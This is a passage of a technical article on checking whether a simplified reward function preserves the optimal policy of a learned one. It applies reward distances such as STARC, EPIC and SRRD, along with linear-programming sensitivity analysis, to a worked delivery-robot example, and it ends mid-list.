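When the robot has only two paths to choose from, and ignoring ties, any two rewards rank the paths in either the same order or opposite orders, so the standard STARC distance between the rewards is 0 or 1. The table shows the distance from the original reward and the loss in points for the two rewrites from earlier.

| p | No ditch penalty: distance | Loss | Ditch penalty doubled: distance | Loss |
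|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.92 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each rewrite has a distance of 0 in training and the maximum distance at some other value of p. Theorem 53 of Skalse and Abate shows that, under any other transition law, every group of rewards that are equivalent in training contains pairs whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. Other pairs stay at 0, including those that differ only by shaping or positive scaling. EPIC gives each rewrite a single distance for all values of p, which is about 0.08 for both when computed with the earlier random training runs. This distance shows that neither rewrite is safe everywhere, but it doesn't show where each one fails.

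Skalse, Motwani and colleagues don't consider the dependence on the law a real limitation, because the engineer can put the deployment law into the formula. This works if the engineer knows that law or can sample from it. An engineer who knows only that p will lie between 0.90 and 0.99 has to calculate the distance across the whole range. Testing only 0.98, 0.96 and 0.85 would have missed the failure of the delivery-only reward.

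The STARC distance also doesn't measure how many points are at stake. At p = 0.9499, just below 0.95, the short path is worth 8.998 under the original reward and the long path 9.0. A robot that follows the delivery-only reward loses only 0.002 points, but the distance is 1 because 0.002 is the whole difference between the best and worst policies. An engineer with a tolerance in points has to multiply the distance by the range of returns to decide whether it matters.

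### Estimating a distance from samples

A computer can calculate all three distances exactly in small environments but has to estimate them in larger ones, and the errors can be large. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated a STARC distance with a maximum of 2 for hand-written rewards on a simulated robot arm. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, weaker target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. These are in the right order, so the estimates are good enough for ranking several learned rewards, but not for checking a simplification, which requires knowing whether the distance is zero.

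Nyanhongo and colleagues add that STARC with VAL requires a value function for each reward, which can take about as much computing as training a policy, and comparing rewards directly was partly meant to avoid that. They prefer distances that need only samples of steps, but fault EPIC and DARD for requiring samples of most of the relevant steps. A 10 × 10 gridworld has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state if any square can lead to any other, while an agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400. Missing combinations distort the averages in the canonical form, so shaping no longer cancels properly.

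Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds further averages to the canonical form so that it tolerates samples with many gaps. They tested it in settings ranging from gridworlds to the strategy game StarCraft II and a database of hospital records. It worked better than the earlier distances for identifying when two learned rewards came from the same agent.

Gaps in the data matter less when simplifying a reward, because both functions can be evaluated on any step that can be constructed. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distances mainly for datasets that include the true reward, and in simplification the learned reward serves as the true one. If the two rewards differ only by shaping with a known potential Φ, there is no need to estimate a distance. Subtracting γΦ(s') − Φ(s) from the simplified reward should give back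 the learned one on every step, and any difference points to a mistake in the code.

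## Testing a change in the reward while the transition probabilities stay fixed

Operations researchers usually apply sensitivity analysis to a linear program, in which a planner picks non-negative quantities to maximise their price-weighted sum, subject to linear constraints. A Markov decision process can also take this form, with rewards in place of prices. The standard methods for price changes therefore also work for a simplified reward if the transition probabilities stay fixed.

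### The decision process as a linear program

The quantities to choose are discounted visit frequencies. For each state s and action a, x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes a in s, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ. The expected return is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the program maximises

Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

over all x(s, a) ≥ 0 that satisfy, for every state s',

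Σ x(s', b) − γ Σ T(s' | s, a) x(s, a) = μ(s').

The first sum in the constraint runs over the actions b available in s', and the second runs over all states and actions. The term μ(s') is the probability of starting in s'. The constraint requires the visits to a state to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals.

The rewards are the coefficients of the objective, and the transition probabilities appear in the constraint matrix. If the reward depends on the next state, each coefficient is the average Σ T(s' | s, a) r(s, a, s'), so the objective also depends on the transition probabilities.

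For the delivery robot, which starts at the depot with p = 0.98, the program maximises 9.6 x(short) + 10 x(from W), subject to

x(short) + x(long) = 1,
x(from W) = 0.9 x(long),
x(tow) = 0.9 × 0.02 x(short).

Always taking the short path gives x(short) = 1 and a return of 9.6. Always taking the long path gives x(long) = 1, x(from W) = 0.9 and a return of 9.0.

*Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters* (Tan and Hartman, 2011) cites Manne (1960) for the linear programming formulation but works from the Bellman equation, which gives the same optimality conditions without setting up the program. The linear program is more useful when the agent has another constraint, such as a cap on the average number of ditch landings, because the cap only adds a row to the program. *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) uses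 one generic linear program to study sensitivity in such problems.

### Reduced costs are advantages with the sign reversed

Every linear program has a dual, which puts a price on each constraint. The decision process has one constraint per state, and the price of a state is its value V(s). The dual program looks for the lowest values that satisfy

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s' | s, a) V(s')

for every state and action. The reduced cost of an action is the left side minus the right side, which is −A(s, a). It is zero for the actions that the current policy uses, and the policy is optimal if no action has a negative reduced cost.

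MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 12* explains reduced costs using a furniture company that makes desks, tables and chairs. Its best plan is 2 desks, 8 chairs and no tables, for a profit of $280. A table earns $30 but takes finishing and carpentry hours that are worth $35 in the current plan, so if the company were forced to make one, its profit would fall by $5. Similarly, the robot's long path has a reduced cost of 0.6 because it is worth 9.0 but takes up a visit to the depot, which is worth 9.6.

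Changing the rewards does not change the constraints, so the old policy is still available with the same visit frequencies. To confirm that it is still optimal, an engineer only has to check that the reduced costs are still non-negative. The reward for an unused action affects only that action's reduced cost. For example, the furniture company should not make tables unless they earn more than $35. The reward for an action in use affects the value of every state that leads to it, so it can change many reduced costs at once. Desks are in the company's plan, and their profit can be anywhere from $56 to $80 without changing that plan.

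The starting probabilities μ are on the right-hand side of the constraints and don't appear in the reduced costs. In most linear programs, changing the right-hand side can still make the current solution infeasible by turning one of its variables negative. Here the variables are a policy's visit frequencies, which are never negative wherever the policy starts. This is the linear-programming version of the earlier result that optimal policies don't depend on the starting states.

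Reduced costs also show whether a new action is worth taking. Jensen and Bard's *Sensitivity Analysis* describes this as pricing out a new column, where the old solution remains optimal if the column's reduced cost is non-negative. Suppose the depot hires a courier, and handing over the parcel ends the run with a guaranteed 9.7 points under both the original and the delivery-only reward. Under the original reward, the depot's value is 9.6, so the courier's reduced cost is −0.1 and the robot should use the courier. Under the delivery-only reward, the depot's value is 9.8, so the reduced cost is +0.1 and the robot should keep taking the short path. Two rewards that lead to the same choices among the existing actions can therefore lead to different choices when an action is added, even if the existing transition probabilities stay the same.

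### The cone of rewards that keep a policy optimal

For a fixed policy π, let T_π be its matrix of transition probabilities and r_π the list of rewards for its actions. Its values are

V^π = (I − γT_π)⁻¹ r_π,

where I is the identity matrix. The values are linear in the rewards. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every state s and action a,

r(s, π(s)) − r(s, a) + γ Σ [T(s' | s, π(s)) − T(s' | s, a)] V^π(s') ≥ 0.

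Each of these inequalities is linear in the rewards and has no constant term, so it cuts the space of rewards in half along a plane through zero. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone, which is the policy's optimality region. Any positive multiple of a reward in the cone is also in the cone, and so is the sum of any two rewards in it.

Let the robot earn y for a delivery by the short path and w for a delivery from the waypoint, and let it lose c in the ditch. The short path is optimal when

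0.98y − 0.02c − 0.9w ≥ 0.

The left side, the reduced cost of the long path, is 0.6 for the original reward, 0.8 for the delivery-only reward and 0.4 for the reward with the ditch penalty doubled, so all three rewards are in the cone. Any weighted average of them is also in the cone, because the cone is convex.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the same kind of set when they characterised all the rewards that make an expert's policy optimal. With state-only rewards, r(s) is the same for every action in s and cancels, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in a short proof. What remains is the condition that the expert's action leads to next states of at least as high an average value as any other action:

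(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli write in *Offline Inverse RL* that researchers have redefined inverse reinforcement learning as estimating the whole set of rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour, and leave the choice of a single reward until later.

The cone always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, for which every policy is optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Setting the robot's reward to zero everywhere would therefore pass a test that only checks whether the short path is still optimal. A stricter test requires every unused action to have a reduced cost above zero under both the original and the simplified reward, which makes the policy the only optimal one for each.

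Potential shaping and next-state averaging keep a reward inside the cone because they don't change any advantage. Being in the cone therefore doesn't distinguish rewrites that are safe under any transition probabilities from those that are safe only under the training ones.

### Ranges for one reward at a time

Ranging, the simplest tool, changes one reward and holds the others fixed. The permitted change is the reduced cost divided by the rate at which changing the reward lowers it. For the robot, the long path's reduced cost falls by 0.98 if the reward for a delivery by the short path drops by one point, by 0.9 if the reward for a delivery from the waypoint rises by one point, and by only 0.02 if the penalty increases by one point.

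| Reward | Learned value | The short path stays optimal if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery by the short path | 10 | at least 9.39 |
| Delivery from the waypoint | 10 | at most 10.67 |
| Ditch penalty | 10 | at most 40 |

In a larger process, the engineer repeats the division for every unused action and keeps the tightest limit. The engineer can see from the ranges that deleting or doubling the ditch penalty is harmless in training, but raising it to 50 is not.

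The penalty has by far the widest range of the three because the robot lands in the ditch on only 2% of its trips under the transition probabilities used in training. A wide range therefore does not mean that a reward is unimportant.

### Several rewards at once

Most simplifications change many rewards together, but the range for a single reward is valid only while the others stay fixed. The 100 percent rule covers simultaneous changes. It expresses each change as a share of the largest change that the range permits in that direction. If the shares add up to at most 100%, the old policy is still optimal. *On the 100% rule of sensitivity analysis in linear programming* (Cai and Cai, 1997) traces the rule to a textbook by Bradley, Hax and Magnanti.

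The rule follows from convexity. The learned reward is in the cone, and so is each reward obtained by moving a single number to the end of its range. A combined change whose shares add up to at most 100% is a weighted average of these points, so it is in the cone as well. (Where a range has no end, any change in that direction has a share of zero.)

Suppose a rewrite lowers the reward for a delivery by the short path from 10 to 9.6 and raises the reward for a delivery from the waypoint from 10 to 10.4. Each change alone is well within its allowed range, which is 0.61 for the decrease and 0.67 for the increase. But the changes take up 0.4/0.61 = 65% and 0.4/0.67 = 60% of those ranges, or 125% in total, and the robot does switch to the long path, which is now worth 0.9 × 10.4 = 9.36 against 0.98 × 9.6 − 0.2 = 9.21 for the short path. If each change is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the total is 63% and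 the short path stays ahead by 9.40 to 9.18.

A total above 100% doesn't prove that the policy changes, and even the safest rewrites can exceed it. If an engineer doubles all the robot's rewards, the waypoint delivery alone uses 10/0.67 = 1,500% of its range, yet doubling is positive scaling and can't affect the choice. Shaping with Φ(W) = 12 also preserves the policy, but it raises the immediate reward for choosing the long path by 10.8 when the range permits 0.6.

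The 100 percent rule is therefore of limited use to someone who has both reward functions. They can evaluate the old policy under the simplified reward by solving a system of linear equations, one per state, and then check the reduced costs. This gives an exact answer without a new optimisation. The rule is useful when only the sizes of the changes are known, for instance before anyone has fitted the simpler model.

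### One percentage for every reward

Wendell (1985), in *The Tolerance Approach to Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming*, replaced the separate ranges with a single number, the tolerance. This is the largest percentage by which all the chosen coefficients can be off at once, in any combination of directions, with the same solution still optimal. In the worst case for each unused action, every error favours that action. The action's tolerance is therefore its reduced cost divided by the sum of the absolute contributions to that reduced cost. The policy's tolerance is the smallest of these values over all unused actions.

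The contributions to the long path's reduced cost are 9.8, 0.2 and 9.0, so the robot's tolerance is

0.6 / (9.8 + 0.2 + 9.0) = 3.2%.

This figure is useful for deciding how coarsely to round. Rounding to three significant digits changes a number by at most 0.5%, which is safe here, but rounding to two can change it by almost 5%, which might not be safe.

Outside knowledge about the coefficients can raise the tolerance considerably. Wendell and Chen (2010), in *Tolerance Sensitivity Analysis*, give an example with the objective 12x₁ + 20x₂ + 18x₃ + 40x₄ and two resource constraints, where the tolerance is 8.47%. It rises to 12.93% if the planner knows that the 12 is between 11.5 and 12.5, and to 17.24% if the 12 is exact. Someone simplifying a reward has this kind of knowledge because they know which numbers they left unchanged. If they change only the robot's ditch penalty, the tolerance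 is 0.6/0.2 = 300%, which gives the same limit of 40 as before.

The main weakness, which Wendell and Chen acknowledge, is that the tolerance is often at or near zero in problems of moderate or large size, because such problems tend to have several optimal or almost optimal solutions. Suppose the robot had another one-step path with a separate reward of 9.599. The tolerance would drop to about 0.005%, although a robot that took this path by mistake would lose a thousandth of a point. A learned reward for an environment with thousands of states would probably have many such near-ties. A tiny tolerance is then a poor reason to reject a simplification, since it measures how easily the policy changes and not how much reward is lost when it does.

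### When one number appears in many rewards

Tan and Hartman let rewards depend on a few shared parameters. Each reward is a known constant plus a weighted sum of the parameters, so an error in one parameter can change the rewards for many states and actions at once.

Their example is a shop that sells an item for $150. Each period, customers want zero, one or two items with equal probability. The stock ranges from three items in store to one item owed to a customer. Each item costs $20 to produce and $5 per period to store, and the discount factor is 0.9. The manager is unsure of the fixed cost of placing an order (estimated at $40) and the penalty for owing an item (estimated at $100). With these estimates, the best policy is to restock to three items whenever the stock falls below two.

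If only the ordering cost is wrong, the policy stays optimal as long as the true cost is between 46% below the estimate and 4% above it, or roughly $22 to $42. If only the penalty is wrong, the true penalty can be up to 3% below the estimate or any amount above it. The tight limits of 4% and 3% both come from the decision to order when one item is left, where ordering is worth only $0.85 more than waiting, out of an expected discounted profit of $858.50 from that state.

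When both estimates can be wrong at once, the tolerance is 0.85/(19.6 + 30) = 1.7%, which Tan and Hartman round to 2%. The 19.6 is smaller than one might expect because errors in the ordering cost partly cancel. A shop that waits avoids the ordering cost now but is more likely to owe an item next period and have to order then.

The cancellation depends on the ordering cost being wrong by the same percentage everywhere. Tan and Hartman also let the error vary by state and by period. The 19.6 then becomes 60.4, and the tolerance falls to 0.9%. They prove that the tolerance for varying errors is never larger than the tolerance for constant errors, and that letting errors vary over time as well as by state does not lower it further.

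That second tolerance is usually the relevant one for a simplified reward. A decision tree fitted to a neural network gives rewards that are too high in some states and too low in others, rather than wrong by the same percentage everywhere.

The gap can be much larger than in the shop. If the robot's two delivery rewards are a single parameter d, the condition for the short path becomes 0.08d − 0.02c ≥ 0, so the penalty c can be up to four times the delivery reward. The tolerance is 0.6/(0.8 + 0.2) = 60%, compared with 3.2% when the two delivery rewards can have different errors. This is an argument for simplified rewards that use the same number wherever the same event occurs. They are easier to read, and an error in a shared number is less likely to change the robot's choice.

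### Following the reward past the end of its range

A range ends at the first change of policy and leaves open what happens afterwards. Parametric programming continues past that point. It draws a line through the space of rewards, for example from the learned reward to the simplified one,

r_θ = (1 − θ) r_learned + θ r_simplified,

and tracks the optimal policy as θ goes from 0 to 1.

For any fixed policy, the return changes linearly with θ. The best attainable return is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex and piecewise linear, with a bend wherever the optimal policy changes. ZIB's *Sensitivity Analysis for LPs* gives the matching result for minimisation, and adds that where the optimum is unique, the gradient with respect to the coefficients is the solution. In a decision process, that solution is the list of visit frequencies. As the robot's ditch penalty c grows, its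 best return is 9.8 − 0.02c until c = 40 and a constant 9.0 from then on. The slope is minus the share of runs that land in the ditch, which is 2% before c = 40 and zero afterwards.

When the rewrite changes the ditch penalty from 10 to 50, the penalty at θ is 10 + 40θ. The policy changes at θ = 0.75, where the penalty reaches 40, so the engineer could make three quarters of the change safely. In a larger process, the line may cross several optimality regions. Each region is convex, so a policy that stops being optimal along the line never becomes optimal again. If the old policy is optimal at both ends, it is therefore optimal at every point between them.

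Dimény and Koltai (2020), in *Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS*, recommend plotting the whole graph when an estimate is close to the end of its range. They compare three small programs in which a resource is at 14.5 and the current range ends at 15. Beyond 15, the value of an extra unit falls from 1.04 to 1.00 in one program and to 0.43 in another, while the third has no feasible solution. A change in rewards can't make a decision process infeasible, but the point about slopes still applies. Leaving a range may matter a lot or hardly at all, and the range alone doesn't show which.

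White and El-Deib (1986), in *Parameter Imprecision in Finite State, Finite Action Dynamic Programs*, start from a set of possible parameter values instead of a line. They assume that rewards depend linearly, up to a constant, on the parameter, which stays fixed during the process, and that the agent learns nothing more about its value. They look for every policy that is optimal for at least one value in the set, using a version of policy iteration when the process has no final step. They also give conditions under which some policy has the best worst case over the set.

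If the search returns just one policy, the uncertainty about the parameter has no effect on behaviour. In training, the robot takes the short path for any ditch penalty between 0 and 30, so a simplifier could choose any penalty in that range. For penalties between 0 and 60, the search returns both paths, so the choice of penalty affects which path the robot takes.

### Why solver output can mislead

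Commercial solvers print ranges next to the solution, but these ranges apply to the solver's basis rather than to the solution itself. A basis is a set of as many variables as there are constraints, chosen so that setting all the other variables to zero determines the solution. A solution usually has one basis, but if a variable in the basis is also zero, the solution is degenerate and can have several bases with different ranges. Koltai and Tatay (2011), in *A practical approach to sensitivity analysis in linear programming under degeneracy*, warn that most linear-programming software gives misleading sensitivity information in this case.

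Decision processes are degenerate whenever the optimal policy leaves some state unvisited. Suppose the robot always starts at the depot and can quit at the waypoint W for a reward of 0. On the short path it never reaches W, so every frequency at W is zero. A solver might arrive at a basis that contains "short" and "go on from W". The value of W is then 10, and the solver reports 10 as the upper limit on the reward for quitting there. Another optimal basis contains "short" and "long", with "long" at a frequency of zero. With this basis, both the value of W and the reported limit are 9.6/0.9 = 10.67.

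Both limits are correct, but they apply to robots in different states. Quitting is the best action for a robot at W once the reward for quitting exceeds 10, but a robot at the depot leaves the short path only when that reward exceeds 10.67. An engineer who cares about every state can avoid the ambiguity by giving each one a positive starting probability in the program. This leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Every state then has a positive frequency, so each basis contains exactly one action per state, and the limit is 10. Tan and Hartman's conditions, which apply to every state, give the same limit.

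Dimény and Koltai show how the same problem affects prices. In their six-month production plan, the solver gives a price of −24.18 for demand in the first month. Because the solution is degenerate, that price is correct only for a fall in demand, and a rise has a different price. Someone reading state values off a solver could make the same error at W, where 10 and 10.67 are both valid dual prices but the robot can earn only 10 from there.

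A range test can also miss a change that breaks a tie between optimal paths. At p = 0.95, the robot's two paths tie under the original reward, and the solver returns whichever it finds first. The printed range allows the reward for a delivery by the short path to rise but not fall if the solver returns the short path, and to fall but not rise if it returns the long path. Neither range shows that the other path was also optimal. The delivery-only reward therefore passes a range test for the short path at this value of p, even though it breaks the tie.

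*Sensitivity analysis in linear programming* (1997) discusses analyses based on the optimal partition and on optimal values as alternatives to bases. For a decision process, the partition lists which actions have zero reduced cost and which have positive reduced cost. Two rewards with the same list have the same optimal policies, including ties. With a learned reward, rounding error makes zero hard to distinguish from a very small number, so the engineer also has to decide how small a reduced cost counts as a tie.

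### Reward ranges under another transition law

All the numbers so far used p = 0.98. For a general p, the short path is optimal when

py − (1 − p)c − 0.9w ≥ 0,

so a shift in p tilts the boundary of the cone. With both delivery rewards at 10, the largest ditch penalty that keeps the robot on the short path is (10p − 9)/(1 − p).

| p | Largest penalty that keeps the short path optimal |
|---|---|
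| 0.99 | 90 |
| 0.98 (training) | 40 |
| 0.96 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 10 |
| 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 0 |

An engineer who computed the range under the training transition probabilities and still used it at p = 0.90 would rely on a limit of 40, when the correct limit is 0. The tolerance also shrinks, from 3.2% in training to 1.1% at p = 0.96 and zero at p = 0.95.

The table also shows why the rewrites led to different paths earlier. Two penalties lead to different paths when the limit falls between them. At p = 0.96 the limit is 15, which falls between the original penalty of 10 and the doubled penalty of 20. At p = 0.92 the limit is 2.5, which falls between the original penalty and a penalty of 0. In training the limit is 40, above all three penalties, so no reward range computed there could have revealed either difference. To find them, the engineer has to vary the transition probabilities, which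 changes the constraint matrix of the program.

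## Testing a change in the transition probabilities

Operations researchers have written less about changes in the constraint matrix, which holds the transition probabilities, than about changes in the coefficients of the objective. Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues (2016) note in *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* that most textbook sensitivity analysis covers only the objective and the right-hand side of the constraints.

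### Why values stop being linear

A change in the transition probabilities also changes a policy's visit frequencies, so the policy's value is generally not linear in those probabilities. The value of the delivery robot's short path, 20p − 10, is linear in p only because the robot leaves the depot once and never comes back.

Suppose the truck now tows the robot from the ditch back to the depot for another try. If the robot takes the short path every time, the value V of the depot satisfies

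V = 10p + (1 − p)(−10 + 0.81V),

where 0.81 is the discount for two steps, one into the ditch and one back to the depot. Solving for V gives

V = (20p − 10) / (0.19 + 0.81p).

The long path is still worth 9.0, so the two paths tie at p = 0.921. Under the delivery-only reward, the short path is worth 10p / (0.19 + 0.81p), and the tie is at p = 0.631. Linear extrapolation from the values and slopes at the training value, p = 0.98, would put the ties at 0.918 and 0.490. The first estimate is close, but the second is 0.14 too low.

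*Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (Istace, Derval and colleagues, 2026) compares changes to the three parts of a linear program. When the objective coefficients or the right-hand side change along a line, the optimal value is continuous and piecewise linear. When the constraint matrix changes, the optimal value is a ratio of polynomials between breakpoints, and it can jump. The paper cites three conditions from Zuidwijk (2005) for a basis to stay optimal: its part of the matrix must remain invertible, its variables must remain non-negative, and the reduced costs must remain non-negative.

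A change in the transition probabilities is easier to test in a decision process than in a general linear program. With a discount factor below 1, every policy has finite, non-negative visit frequencies whatever the transition probabilities are, so the first two conditions always hold. An engineer therefore only has to check the reduced costs.

### Exact switch points when one row changes

A row of the transition law lists the probabilities T(s' | s, a) for one state and one action. Suppose that only the row for state k and the action the policy takes there changes, moving along a line from its training value t to t + θd. The entries of d add up to zero, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

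Treat V(k) as unknown for the moment. Nothing has changed in any other state, so the value of each one is a fixed number plus a fixed multiple of V(k):

V(s) = a_s + b_s V(k).

Here a_s is the discounted reward that the agent expects to collect before it first reaches k, and b_s is the average discount that applies when it gets there. For k itself, a is 0 and b is 1. Putting these expressions into the equation for k gives

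V(k) = Σ [t(s') + θd(s')] [ r(k, s') + γa_s' + γb_s' V(k) ],

where r(k, s') is the reward for the policy's action in k when it leads to s'. Both the part without V(k) and the multiplier of V(k) are linear in θ, so the solution is a ratio of two linear functions,

V(k) = (A + Bθ) / (C + Dθ).

The denominator is 1 minus the average discount on the agent's next return to k, so it is never smaller than 1 − γ. In the truck example, it is 0.19 + 0.81p.

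The other values and the advantages of all unused actions have the same denominator. This denominator is positive, so the sign of an advantage depends only on its numerator, which is linear in θ and crosses zero at most once. Each unused action therefore has at most one switch point, which can be found with one division. The old policy is optimal on an interval that ends at the nearest switch point on each side. If the changed row belongs to an unused action, the policy's values don't change, and the advantage of that action is linear in θ.

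Istace and colleagues derive a ratio of the same form for a linear program in which one constraint changes. They use the Sherman–Morrison formula to update the inverse of a matrix after this kind of change, which avoids solving the whole system again. Between breakpoints, three numbers describe the result completely.

The argument also works if the row can change in any direction, because each advantage then has the same sign as a linear function of all the probabilities in the row. The rows for which the old policy is optimal therefore form a convex set with flat sides, so if the policy is optimal at every corner of a box of possible rows, it is optimal everywhere inside the box.

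### When many rows change together

A wet floor affects every movement the robot makes, so one parameter can change many rows of the transition matrix at once. The value of a policy is then a ratio of polynomials in that parameter, and their degree can be as high as the number of states whose rows change. An advantage can therefore cross zero several times as the parameter varies, and the engineer generally has to find the crossings numerically.

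The optimality region can also consist of separate pieces. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes across a yard, and it crosses each icy patch safely with probability p. The first route takes two steps, with one patch in each. The robot receives a reward of 10 at the end if it crosses both patches safely and nothing otherwise, so with γ = 0.9 the expected return is 9p². The second route takes one step and has one patch. The reward is 8 if the robot crosses safely and −2 if it doesn't, so the expected return is 10p − 2. The two-patch route is better when p is below about 0.26 or above about 0.85, and the one-patch route is better in between. An engineer who tested only p = 0.2 and p = 0.9 would find the same optimal policy both times and miss the range where it changes.

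If a policy is optimal for two reward functions, it is also optimal for every reward function on the line between them. The same is true when only one row of the transition probabilities changes along a line.

Testing the corners becomes valid again if the rows can vary independently of each other. The numerator of each advantage is then linear in any one row while the others stay fixed, so it takes its lowest and highest values at corners. The old policy is therefore optimal for every allowed combination of rows exactly when it is optimal for every combination of corners. The same products of unknowns appear in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* (Mastin and Jaillet, 2012), which bounds the loss from misjudged probabilities.

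An engineer could treat the three icy patches as independent, with each probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. At one corner of this range, the two-patch route has both probabilities at 0.2 and is worth 0.36, while the one-patch route has 0.9 and is worth 7. The two-patch route therefore correctly fails the corner test. But the test is conservative, because it also covers combinations of probabilities that would never occur when all three patches have the same weather.

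### How far a probability can move

In *Robust analysis of discounted Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities*, Lou, Hou and Lou (2020) use the term "robust range" for the probabilities at which a given policy stays optimal. To find it, they replace the uncertain probabilities with unknowns, solve the policy's value equations in terms of those unknowns, and substitute the results into the optimality inequalities for the actions the policy doesn't use.

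Their example has two states, two actions in each state and a discount factor of 0.9. The only uncertain number, λ, is the probability of staying in state 1 after action 2, which they estimate at 0.6. The rewards in state 1 are 6 for action 1 and 8 for action 2, and in state 2 they are 1 and 3. The best policy takes action 2 in both states, and the value of state 1 is then

V(1) = (4.94 − 2.7λ) / (0.118 − 0.09λ),

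or 51.9 at λ = 0.6. Action 1 becomes better in state 1 when V(1) falls below 45.3, which happens at λ = 0.293. (Lou and colleagues give 0.284 because they round the coefficients.) It never becomes better in state 2. The policy is therefore optimal for every λ from 0.293 to 1, and they call it strongly robust.

How wide the range needs to be depends on how accurate the estimate is. The estimate of 0.6 comes from a single run in which the observer saw the state only three times. Under the paper's likelihood formula, λ = 0.2 makes those observations about 74% as likely as the best estimate does. The data therefore give little reason to rule out λ = 0.2, where the policy is no longer optimal.

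In *Sensitivity analysis in discrete dynamic programming* (1988), Hopp looks for the smallest changes in later stages of a process that would alter the first decision. He derives lower bounds on these changes and uses them to find ranges for the rewards. Tan and Hartman explain that his analysis starts from changes in the values of future states. This makes it useful for transition probabilities too, because later probabilities can affect the first decision only through those values.

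For the robot at the depot, with the truck ending the run as it did originally, the first decision changes only if the long path gains 0.6 points on the short one. In the worst case, the waypoint's value rises by δ and the ditch's value falls by δ, so the long path gains 0.9δ + 0.9 × 0.02δ = 0.918δ. A change after the first step therefore can't alter the decision unless it moves one of these values by at least 0.65. A larger change may or may not alter it. Lou and colleagues' range is exact, but to find it they have to solve the value equations with the unknowns in them.

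### Ranges of discount factors

The discount factor multiplies every transition probability in the constraints, so changing it changes every row. *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting* (Smallwood, 1966) gives a procedure for finding the discount factor at which two policies are equally good, and extends it to map the best policy for every discount factor.

Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, produce such a map with linear programming. They start at a discount factor of zero, where the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. The entries of the solver's table are polynomials in the interest rate, (1 − γ)/γ, instead of numbers. The algorithm finds the point where a reduced cost first reaches zero, changes the corresponding action and continues from there. Because the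 last interval extends to 1, the method also finds a policy that is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1, which Smallwood's procedure doesn't do.

The test uses a taxicab problem from Howard (1960), with three states and two actions in each. In every state, action 1 gives a higher immediate reward, and action 2 leads with a probability of at least 3/4 to state 2, which has the highest rewards. As the discount factor rises, the best policy switches from action 1 to action 2 in one state at a time, first in state 2 at about 0.14, then in state 3 at about 0.52 and finally in state 1 at about 0.79. Only four of the eight possible policies are ever optimal.

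Rounding the reward for action 2 in state 1 from 2.75 to 3 lowers the discount factor at the last switch from 0.789 to 0.766. The other two switches don't move, because the optimal policy doesn't use that action at those discount factors. The rounded reward therefore has the same optimal policy as the original except at discount factors between 0.766 and 0.789.

The polynomials become unwieldy in larger problems, since their degree can reach the number of states. Hordijk and colleagues note that the table for another of Howard's problems, about replacing a car, would have 32,000 entries, each a polynomial of degree 40. They thought a computer could probably handle this, but preferred methods that exploit the structure of the problem.

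### Small changes that cause jumps

Istace and colleagues give a short linear program whose optimal value jumps: maximise x subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 5 and λx ≥ 0. The optimal value is 5 at λ = 0, but drops to 0 for any negative λ, however small. When only the coefficients of the objective change, accepting solutions within a small tolerance of the optimum makes the chosen solution vary continuously. Here the change is in a constraint, and the jump remains whatever the tolerance.

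In a decision process with a fixed discount factor below 1, values change continuously with the transition probabilities. The optimal policy changes abruptly at a switch point, but the old and new policies are equally good there. Jumps in value appear when the agent maximises its long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum.

Suppose an agent must choose between two machines. One earns 1 point per step but breaks permanently with probability q in each step, and the other earns 0.5 points per step forever. The first machine has the higher long-run average if q is zero, but its average falls to 0 if q is even one in a million, because it will eventually break. With discounting, the first machine is worth 1/(1 − γ + γq) and the second 0.5/(1 − γ), so they are equal at q = (1 − γ)/γ. This is 0.111 for γ = 0.9 and 0.001 for γ = 0.999.

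With a high discount factor, simplifying the reward may therefore change the choice only within a very small range of q. If the simplification lowers the second machine's 0.5 to 0.25, the tie moves to three times the original q. For γ = 0.999, the two rewards then lead to different choices only between about 0.001 and 0.003. A test that increased q in steps of 0.01 from zero would miss this difference. Probabilities that are zero in training need particular care, because a result for zero may not hold for a value just above it.

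Avrachenkov and colleagues study the limit itself, under the name singular perturbation. Let ρ be the interest rate, (1 − γ)/γ, and let v be the value multiplied by 1 − γ, which keeps it from growing without limit. The constraints on the values are then

(1 + ρ)v(s) − Σ T(s' | s, a) v(s') ≥ ρ r(s, a).

Setting ρ to zero removes the rewards from the program, so its solution would be the same for every reward. The correct limit keeps a second list of unknowns, u, and adds the constraints

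v(s) + u(s) − Σ T(s' | s, a) u(s') ≥ r(s, a).

The limit as γ approaches 1 is provably the linear program that researchers already used for long-run average rewards. An engineer who wants a certificate for average rewards has to use that program, because substituting γ = 1 into the discounted program gives the wrong answer.

### Laying the regions of two rewards over each other

The methods so far follow one reward and usually one policy, but testing a simplification requires a map for the original reward and another for the simplified one. The procedure below is built from parametric programming and is not an established test.

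1. Describe the allowed transition laws with a few parameters, such as p between 0.8 and 1.
2. Find the optimal policy for the original reward under the training law, and solve for the points where it stops being optimal.
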